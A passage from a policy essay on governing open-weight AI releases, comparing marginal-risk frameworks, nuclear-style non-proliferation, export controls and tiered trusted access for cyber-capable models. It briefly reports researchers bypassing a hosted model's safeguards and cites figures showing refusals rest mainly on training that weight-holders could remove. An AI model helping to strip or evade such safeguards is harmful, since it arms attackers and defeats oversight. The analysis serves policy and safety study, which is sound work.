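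A shared vocabulary would make such disagreements visible and would place little burden on developers. But it supplies only part of the calculation, because a profile describes what an attacker can do, not how many such people exist or how many would try. Zhang also deliberately leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

### Distance from the closed frontier

In 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the developer Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which applies the concept of marginal risk to whole releases. They recommend basing the scrutiny of an open-weight model on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards. One that equals them would go through standard tests and follow shared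 safety guidance. A model well below them would need only simplified testing and industry self-regulation.

The reasoning is that a model adds little danger if it only repeats what people can already get easily elsewhere. Concordia AI and Z.ai adapt this approach to open weights by asking developers to test the most dangerous version that a well-funded attacker could make from the model, with its safeguards removed. They would also set the danger threshold lower for an open model than for a hosted one, because anyone can use the published files and nobody can monitor that use. One professional team can remove the safeguards and post the result for people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

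A developer using the framework also considers where people will use the model and how well society could cope with its misuse. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and too dangerous in one that doesn't. That is reasonable in principle, but people in both countries can download the same files, so the decision should be based on the less prepared country.

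Scaling scrutiny to a model's distance from the frontier spares small developers a burden they could hardly bear. It also suits Z.ai, whose open models mostly trail the American leaders. A bigger problem is that the frontier moves, so an open model six months behind the best closed ones gets less scrutiny than one that equals them, even if its capabilities would have caused alarm a year earlier. The closed models may also refuse dangerous requests that the open one will fulfil once its safeguards are removed. The requirement to test the model without safeguards addresses this second problem, but only if the results can override the level of scrutiny set by its distance from the frontier.

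### Small increases and moving baselines

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each looks acceptable. They give no figures, but if ten releases each raised the risk by 5%, for example, the total risk would rise by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). In the fraud example, the annual harm would go from $20 million to about $32.6 million, although no single release would add more than $1.6 million.

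If evaluators compare each release with the situation just before it, the ten differences add up exactly to the total increase in risk. The mistake is to approve each difference separately and never look at the sum.

A defender of the marginal-risk approach could also say that ten releases will rarely add 5% each, because a criminal who already has a good model gains almost nothing from another that is no better. But the same reasoning lets developers use other dangerous models as an excuse. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen published safety policies referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that the extra risk would be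 small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a lower score for allowing a similar comparison to justify deployment.

Williams and colleagues show that for a second unsafe model to add no risk of misuse, criminals would have to know about the first and be able to switch to it easily, and the two models would have to be no more useful together than separately. These conditions may not hold. Accidental harm also rises with the number of users, so if one chatbot gives some users bad medical advice, a second with the same fault will harm more people. Williams and colleagues add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

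The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects that the concept of marginal risk justifies unacceptable risk-taking. If enough developers are reckless, each one's marginal risk can be so small that none seems responsible for a nearly certain disaster. In an example adapted from the discussion there, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 99.2%. If one developer stops, the chance falls only to 96%, so each can truthfully say that its marginal risk is about three percentage points.

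Open weights make the moving baseline harder to correct. If a hosted competitor repairs its safeguards, the baseline improves again, but a published model stays in the baseline permanently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore rejects judging an open-weight release against earlier ones and calls the practice "a slippery slope".

In the policy that Williams and colleagues examined, OpenAI would lower its safeguards in response to a competitor only after rigorously confirming what the competitor had done and concluding that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. It would also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Staying more protective slows a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one, since each developer could lower its safeguards to just above a competitor's. Confirming what a competitor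 has done is difficult, because companies keep many of their safeguards secret and struggle to measure even their own models' abilities.

A better reply is to keep measuring marginal risk but fix the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

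Developers should report both comparisons. The fixed baseline shows how much danger has built up, and the current one shows how much of it a developer could still prevent by withholding the next model. If both figures are high, withholding the model would help. If only the first is high, the dangerous ability is already public, and better defences will do more good than withholding the model. Reporting both answers the compounding objection fairly well, provided that somebody tracks the total. A single developer has little reason to do so, and Concordia AI and Z.ai only recommend that developers review the trend periodically.

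### Catastrophes without a record

The method works best on harms such as fraud, which happen often enough to count. Catastrophes provide no such record, as Narayanan and Kapoor objected, and their absence so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. By the usual 95% standard, 80 years without a certain kind of attack is compatible with any constant yearly probability up to about 3.7%. If a release doubled the true probability from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, nobody could detect the change from the record for thousands of years. Yet if the attack would do $10 trillion of damage, the added harm would average $1 billion a year. An error of a factor of 100 in the probability, which is quite possible here, would change that figure to $10 million or $100 billion.

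Williams and colleagues give the usual defence, that relative risk can be compared even when nobody knows the absolute probability. Researchers can give one group of people the model and another group only a search engine, and see which gets further. This is useful, but the result is a ratio, which doesn't show how large the risk is. A model that triples an attacker's chance of success may be tolerable if the chance was one in a billion and intolerable if it was one in a thousand. For these harms, the trials can show that a model helps attackers, but they barely reduce the uncertainty about how much damage it will do.

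Trial results are also becoming less reassuring. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added that clearly ruling out its next danger threshold might soon be difficult or impossible.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method can't account for dangers nobody has thought of, and they set aside scenarios in which AI takes control, expecting other approaches to cover both. Their defenders can fairly add that ignorance of the probabilities affects every policy, including a ban, whose drawbacks are also uncertain. But the method lacks a rule for what to do when evidence is missing. "No evidence of marginal risk" can mean that researchers looked carefully and found little, or that nobody knew how to look, and a developer about to publish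 weights should treat these two cases very differently.

### The release policy that follows

A developer that follows this method would assess each new model separately for each serious kind of misuse. Before publishing the weights, it would specify the attackers it is considering, test a version with the safeguards removed, and compare the results with both a fixed baseline and the tools available now. If defenders could remove much of the danger, it would give them time to prepare. It would publish the weights if the remaining harm was small relative to the benefits.

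Concordia AI and Z.ai divide the added risk into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can release the model with open weights if its likely modified versions are also acceptable. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it gradually, and may offer the model as a hosted service while deciding whether to release the weights. Z.ai says it did this with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners test the model before it published the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

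Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund researchers who are independent of the developers to study marginal risk. If the research finds a serious danger, governments can strengthen the likely targets or take other measures. Kapoor and colleagues oppose making open-weight developers responsible for everything users later do with their models, since the developers can't monitor that use.

All of this depends on someone deciding how much residual risk is acceptable. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, established safety standards usually include an explicit method for setting that level, while AI developers mostly name a capability that will trigger more safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored companies on whether they had defined their risk tolerance in terms outsiders could verify, and none reached 25%.

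## The non-proliferation argument: no open release past a danger threshold

Developers who estimate the added harm of each release must still decide what to do when they lack evidence, as with epidemics and other catastrophes that have no record. Advocates of non-proliferation propose a fixed rule. Governments would agree in advance on a level of dangerous ability, and nobody would publish the weights of a model that reached it, even if the model was very useful and its marginal risk looked small. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where governments have relied on such limits since the 1960s.

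### Nuclear thresholds

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. They may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. The other members promise not to acquire such weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and every member agrees to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

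The date was useful because nobody could dispute whether a country had exploded a bomb by then, but it had nothing to do with how dangerous the country was.

Inspectors need a different kind of line, because once a country has exploded a bomb it is too late to stop it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines two in its safeguards glossary. The first concerns enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. The agency classes uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched and treats it as material that a country could make into a bomb without further enrichment. Weapon designers prefer about 90%, but a plant that has reached 20% has done roughly nine-tenths of the work of getting there, so a line at 90% would leave inspectors hardly any time to respond.

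The second line is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a country to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for uranium enriched below 20%. The agency estimates that a country would need seven to ten days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched below 20%. Inspectors have to check more often where the time is shorter. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic, since they assume that the country has already built the factories, tested the processes and made all the non-nuclear parts.

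Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, rejects the common description of the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The IAEA is chronically short of money, and adopting that figure would require it to inspect about twice as often, so its threshold is partly a political compromise.

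Fewer countries acquired nuclear weapons than many people expected. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought that eight more countries might have them by 1973, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, and that many others could follow. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed, since American promises of protection also gave Germany and Japan a reason not to acquire their own.

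### From uranium to AI models

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies this approach to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because chips are physical and hard to make, and a model's ability depends heavily on how much computing went into it. Sellers would need a licence that named the chips and the buyer. Inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be, with help from tamper-evident cameras. A chip could also use the delay of signals to known landmarks to estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if it was in the wrong country.

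The rest of the nuclear system has rough counterparts too.

| Nuclear control | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Chips have far more civilian uses |
| A finished weapon | The weights of a model past the threshold | Anyone who holds the weights can copy them |
| Inspectors measuring material | Evaluators testing models | A test can miss an ability that the model has |
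| The 20% line and the significant quantity | A capability threshold | Ability has no unit like the kilogram |
| The right to peaceful nuclear energy | Access to a hosted model | The host can withdraw it at any time |

The treaty could restrict model weights or the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on publishing certain weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would build on existing export controls to limit the spread of chips. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules and make them consistent.

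Regulators can base the danger threshold on training compute or on capability. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used in training, such as 10²⁶, and the developer can calculate a model's total before training starts. A capability threshold describes what the finished model can do, so it requires testing. Compute is easy to check but only loosely related to danger, so it is more useful for deciding which models need testing, much as the amount of uranium at a site affects how often inspectors come. The decision about open release should depend on the capability threshold.

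### Few attackers, many copies

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about rogue actors, by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. A government can deter a rival by threatening to retaliate, but this does little against a group that wants an epidemic and doesn't expect to survive it. They conclude that governments must limit what such groups can do.

Publication is the worst way for a dangerous ability to spread, because it makes the ability available to everyone. One attacker may be enough to cause an epidemic, since a virus spreads on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would start an epidemic if a model made it possible. If 1,000 biologists have access to the model, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 0.01%, even if vetting achieves nothing, but the chance rises to nearly 10% if a million people download it.

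Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a threshold set at a model as capable as an expert virologist. Nobody would publish the weights of a model above that level, but virologists could still use a hosted version after the company verified who they were, and they would lose access if they misused it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want a nuclear-style licensing system for AI companies because they think good safeguards change too fast for that. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

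Hendrycks and colleagues also don't expect to keep models from China. Security that could stop a superpower's spies might take years to build, and American companies would lose many of their researchers, a good number of whom are Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues are less worried about a stolen copy in a Chinese government laboratory than about a public one, since Beijing has no more interest than Washington in arming terrorists. Their proposal is therefore more achievable than the nuclear comparison suggests, because several governments and companies could have the dangerous model as long as none of them released it publicly.

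They also accept that restriction is temporary. It would give governments time to stockpile protective equipment and strengthen infrastructure, which is the sort of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor want. This partly answers the complaint that non-proliferation neglects defence, though governments would still have to make these preparations.

The evidence of danger has grown since the paper appeared in March 2025, for example with the biosecurity trial that Zhang describes. Support for government power over releases has also grown. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a government power to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. A government could use such a power to enforce a nuclear-style line on publication.

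### What it is worth to wait

Waiting to publish a model's weights has value because the developer can still release them later, whereas a release can't be undone. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large that value can be.

Suppose that publishing a model has a benefit of 1 and that a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm. Waiting for a reliable test of whether the model is dangerous would delay the benefit and reduce its value to 0.8. If *p* is the probability that publication causes a catastrophe, publishing now is worth 1 − 100*p* on average. Waiting is worth about 0.8, because the test would stop a dangerous model from being published. Publishing now is therefore better only if *p* is below 0.2%. A developer could be 99% sure that its model was harmless and still do better to wait.

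At a probability of 2%, the expected loss is 2, twice the whole benefit of the release. But someone else might publish an equally dangerous model, in which case withholding this one prevents nothing. If the probability of that is *q*, publishing now adds an expected loss of only 100*p*(1 − *q*). With *p* at 2%, this falls below 0.2 only when *q* is above 90%.

| Probability that publishing causes a catastrophe | How likely an equivalent model must be for publishing now to be better |
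|---|---|
| 0.1% | Publishing now is better in any case |
| 0.5% | Above 60% |
| 2% | Above 90% |
| 10% | Above 98% |

If a developer could recall its weights in time to prevent 90% of a catastrophe's damage, that damage would fall from 100 to 10, and publishing now would be better at any probability of catastrophe below 2%. Because the developer can't recall them, the acceptable probability in this example is ten times lower, at 0.2%.

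Supporters of open release can dispute the inputs. If the test missed half of the dangerous models, waiting would prevent only half of the expected loss, and the limit would double to 0.4%. At a probability of 2%, an equivalent model would then have to be only 80% likely to justify publishing. The test may also never become available, in which case waiting forfeits the whole benefit of 1 and the developer should publish if the probability is below 1%. Open models might even prevent catastrophes by helping defenders, which would lower *p* and could make it negative.

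A developer can argue that the danger will arrive "anyway" only if another model will be as dangerous, have public weights, and arrive soon. A rival's model that is merely about to match its own on general tests doesn't count. If the other model arrives a year later, withholding the first gives hospitals and software companies an extra year to prepare.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumed size of the catastrophe. If that size were set at 10,000, the limit would be 0.002%, and no existing test could show that a model was below it. If the catastrophe were large enough, the argument would forbid publishing almost anything, including models that nobody now considers dangerous. The calculation is most convincing when there is some specific evidence of danger, such as a trial in which the model helped novices, and when a test could settle the matter in months.

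### Easy copying and many uses

The most obvious difference between weights and uranium is that weights can be copied freely. If someone steals a kilogram of plutonium, there is only that kilogram to find. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American Nunn-Lugar programme helped secure Soviet uranium and chemical weapons, but nobody could do the same for a model that has been on the internet for a week. A nuclear regime can therefore survive a partial failure, whereas a single upload is enough to end all control over that model.

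Critics who call control hopeless are right about models that are already public, but for an unpublished model, easy copying is a reason to take more care before release. It also makes control harder, because the rule has to hold for every developer and every employee with access to the files. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some employees who believe everyone should have the weights to leak them.

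AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, objects that AI is also far more widely useful than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the technology's most important use is a weapon. AI has uses in almost every industry, and most of its military uses, such as planning and maintenance, aren't weapons. Horowitz and Kahn add that training more physicists also makes nuclear weapons easier to build, yet nobody controls physics degrees the way they control arms.

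But a ban on publishing weights is much narrower than a ban on AI. A bank or a hospital could still use the model through its developer, just as a country without nuclear weapons can run a nuclear power station. The comparison with degrees is weak because a physicist takes years to train and can't be copied. Still, the more useful a model is, the more people lose when its weights are withheld. The same weights can advise on viruses and translate contracts, so a company that wanted its own copy for contracts would be denied one because of the viruses.

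Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on national regulators and international standards bodies, such as those for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. This seems right for most uses of AI, but it works less well for the rogue actors whom Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. Airlines follow safety standards because they want to keep their licences to fly, but a terrorist doesn't need a licence to use a downloaded model.

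### Lines without a unit

A model's skill in virology is harder to measure than the weight of a piece of plutonium. Two laboratories testing the same model may get different results, depending on how they phrase the questions, what tools they provide and how hard they try. "Expert-level" is also vague, since a model might beat most virologists at interpreting a failed experiment and still be unable to guide a beginner through an experiment.

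Part of this objection applies to nuclear thresholds as well. The 20% line for highly enriched uranium is a convention, since uranium at 19% isn't much safer than uranium at 20%, and the disagreement between 4 and 8 kilograms of plutonium comes largely from imagining different adversaries. Governments could agree on a similar convention for AI, such as a fixed set of tasks that a model must not help novices complete once its safeguards are removed. Measuring models against that line would be harder than agreeing on it, because AI evaluators have nothing comparable to the physical measurements inspectors use to determine how much highly enriched uranium is present. Evaluators can allow for this by setting the line well below the level they fear, as the IAEA did, but this would keep some harmless models private.

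Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country gains enormously from its first nuclear weapon, even a crude one, whereas the military value of AI rises gradually as models improve. They concede that superintelligence could change this. This is a good argument against expecting any single threshold to settle the balance of power. It is weaker against a rule about terrorism, because a modest improvement in a model could enable a small group to carry out a particular attack that would otherwise have failed.

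Training compute can be quantified, but it measures a model's danger only indirectly. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of more than 95% between training compute and performance on standard benchmarks, which supports using compute to identify the models that need testing. But the models trained with the most compute also tend to be the newest, with better data and training methods, so part of the correlation may reflect those improvements. General performance is also only a rough guide to skill in virology or hacking.

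A more serious difficulty is that the cost of achieving any given ability falls over time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that the best model costs more to train each year, but matching last year's best costs much less. She compares this to a world in which bomb-makers needed less uranium each year, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She says a laptop with a high-end gaming chip can often do what needed a world-class cluster only a couple of years earlier.

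Suppose the computing power needed to train a model with a certain dangerous ability falls by a factor of three every year (another invented figure). If the first such model took 10²⁶ operations to train, a threshold set at that level would cover it. Three years later, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would soon be supervising universities and small companies.

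Toner therefore distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling access to a fixed ability. Chip controls can limit how many organisations can build the largest clusters, which may help governments that worry about a race to superintelligence. They can't permanently stop people from obtaining a model that can help a novice make smallpox. Toner agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about the danger but thinks an indefinite ban would become ineffective and invasive. She supports temporarily delaying open release. She calls the period before everyone has the ability an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders can prepare for a threat they have already seen.

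The disagreement is smaller than her title suggests, since Hendrycks and colleagues also call non-proliferation impermanent. They differ mainly over what happens once it stops working. A threshold at the level of an expert virologist makes sense while few people can train such a model. Once thousands can, enforcing it would require surveillance of ordinary computing, and governments would do better to rely on vaccines and controls over DNA orders.

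### Suppliers outside the agreement

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel. A cartel works only while its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. For AI, the nearest equivalent is advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC dominates production of the best ones, using machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. Even so, smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to learn to make comparable chips in time. They also argue that if slightly older open models are good enough for most businesses, armies and criminals, controlling the very best models will prevent little.

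Events in June 2026 supported them. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two best models. The next day, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*. On June 14, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The weights of Kimi K3 followed six weeks later. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, places that model within one generation of the American frontier.

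Advocates of non-proliferation have two replies. The first is that a close substitute still leaves a gap in abilities. In the earlier calculation, at a 2% risk, publishing was justified only if there was a more than 90% chance of an equally dangerous public model. An open model several months behind doesn't meet that condition for the newest and most dangerous abilities, although it may soon.

The other reply is that outside suppliers could join. The NPT came about because the United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed on little else, both feared that others would get the bomb. France and China did not join until 1992. Hendrycks and colleagues think that China has the same reason to keep dangerous models from terrorists. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights.

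This is probably the best hope for the non-proliferation approach, but the outsiders would have to give something up to join. Non-nuclear countries accepted inspections partly because they could still have nuclear power. The equivalent offer to a country without frontier models is dependable access to someone else's, and the June order showed every foreign customer that Washington could end that access overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the lost trust will be hard to repair. A treaty would need to guarantee civilian access that no single government could cancel.

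The NPT also allows members to withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Only North Korea gained a bomb as a result, whereas a country that left an AI agreement and published a model would make it available to everyone in the world.

### What export controls can reach

Export controls are the part of this approach that already exists. The main American system, the Export Administration Regulations, lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technical information to foreigners. How well the regulations work depends on what the government is trying to control.

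Chips are the simplest case because they have to be shipped and customs officers can find them. Export controls can make training a frontier model slower and more expensive for a foreign developer, but they have little effect on someone running a small model they have already downloaded. Toner calls them useless for stopping someone from putting eight processors in a basement. Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest that three years of controls pushed China to build cheap, open models of its own. By their figures, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. But these figures measure popularity, and nobody knows how good the Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy all the chips they wanted.

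Controls on chipmaking equipment may last longer, because the machines are harder to copy. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reported in October that China's new machines for printing advanced chips were not ready for production, and that maintenance by American and allied companies was helping China's progress.

The legal basis for export controls on closed weights is fairly good. Rozenshtein calls these weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the rule also covered weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, but excluded all open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.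 In May 2025 the Trump administration began to rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

Under that rule, a company could have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to publish them for everyone. The exemption follows from the regulations' general exclusion of widely disseminated software, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains is partly meant to protect the free access to information that the First Amendment guarantees. Licensing published weights would also be impractical, because a licence depends on knowing who the recipient is, and people download the weights anonymously, copy them and pass them on. An essay in Just Security points out that a model would no longer be open if its developer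 had to identify everyone who downloaded it, and that export controls would still do little about misuse inside the United States.

The government can restrict access to a hosted model much more easily. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter of 12 June, which required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards meant to stop people using the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department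 let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts the whole shutdown at 18 days.

It is unclear whether the department had the authority. Mayer Brown lists three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the existing law doesn't cover it. The government could argue that giving a foreign competitor access to a hosted model amounts to handing over the technology, because the competitor can copy the model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on this argument. Skilled programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export. A customer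 with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

Export controls therefore have the most immediate effect on models that their developers still control, and almost none on models that have been openly released. Uren thought in July that the administration was certain to add some Chinese developers to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. A listing could make a developer's next model harder to train, but it would have the same limitation, because people could keep using the models already released.

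*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For a non-proliferation rule, the most important chokepoint is the moment before the developer uploads the weights. Congress could require American developers to get permission at that point, but developers might argue that publishing weights is a form of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats that question as unsettled and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system, however the courts decide.

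## The middle position: test first, then widen access in stages

If a government licensed the publication of weights, supporters of a middle position would want it to base each decision on tests of the model, with no presumption for or against publishing. A developer would test a new model, offer it first to the people it had most reason to trust, and widen access as the test results and its safeguards allowed. It would release the weights last, if at all. Anthropic and OpenAI hold versions of this view, as does the Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where Özcan and colleagues wrote *Beyond the Binary*.

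### Amodei's statement of 27 July

Anthropic published Dario Amodei's answer to the industry letter three days after it appeared. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, had accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them.

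Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or severe repression. This danger depends little on whether models are published, because a company might train the worst one in secret and give it only to the Chinese army. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may increase these risks, because developers can't monitor or withdraw them. But he doesn't think it would help to stop American businesses from running Chinese models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

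He would instead stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. He thinks China can't overtake the United States without American chips. He would crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones using far less computing power. He would also require safety tests before the release of any "sufficiently capable" model, open or closed, but exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities.

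Only the testing requirement deals directly with release. Amodei wants tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger, perhaps through modular training, which Anthropic has studied with the company AE Studio.

He agrees with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejects the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In his example, a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, whereas building a defence would take years even if everything went well.

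Amodei says that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thinks it might, since biological weapons threaten China too. Until then, an American law could require tests of American models and perhaps keep American businesses from using untested foreign ones. By his own argument, the restriction on businesses would do little to stop attackers. He doesn't say what should happen to a model that does badly, though he presumably has in mind the blocking power he called for in June.

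### OpenAI's position

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who described open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that the company had not detailed. OpenAI did not initially sign the July letter, but did so over the weekend before Amodei's reply.

In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *The Defender's Window*, a warning prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had begun earlier in the year to restrict its models' cyber capabilities to trusted defenders. Brockman wrote that other companies had since published open-weight models whose cyber skills were only a few months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had also reported a narrowing gap in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Brockman expected another open model at the end of August to make the threat significantly worse.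 He didn't name it, but he linked to Z.ai's GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

Brockman did not ask anyone to stop that release. He told companies to use the available time to scan their own systems, fix known flaws and apply for access to restricted models before they needed them. He had scanned his personal website with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model anyone could use. It found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and spent an hour fixing them.

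Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out what OpenAI wanted from Congress in September. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, asked for mandatory rules based on a model's capabilities. The rules would include common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting, and would apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier. He did not want them to become "open-weights policy by another name", and argued that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than on being the most capable.

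This makes OpenAI's signature compatible with Brockman's warning as long as open models stay well below the level at which the rules apply. But Lehane expects them to keep getting closer to today's frontier. He also wants developers to monitor their models for behaviour that violates people's intentions, and to show that they have effective safeguards. A developer can do this when a model runs on its own servers, but not when it runs on other people's computers. Unless Congress wrote a separate duty for open models, such a rule could restrict them in the way Lehane says he wants to avoid.

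### How trusted access works

A security engineer who wants to check that a repair works may ask for the same attack code as a criminal. The developer can't tell them apart from the request alone, so under trusted access it also considers who is asking. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, and by April it was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

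OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a working attack on a published flaw in widely used web software. With an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With a vetted account, it writes the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. If the user then asks for an attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses even with a vetted account, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of specialists, complies.

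OpenAI uses two kinds of safeguard. Filters outside the model screen requests, and the model's own training makes it refuse some of them. In August OpenAI introduced two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters for cybersecurity work, and Daybreak Red adds models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as ones for getting around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filters and 2.0% without, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Nearly all the protection against these requests therefore came from the model's training, which anyone who had the weights could try to undo.

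By the end of November, OpenAI had the following levels of access.

| Level | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Ordinary safeguards |
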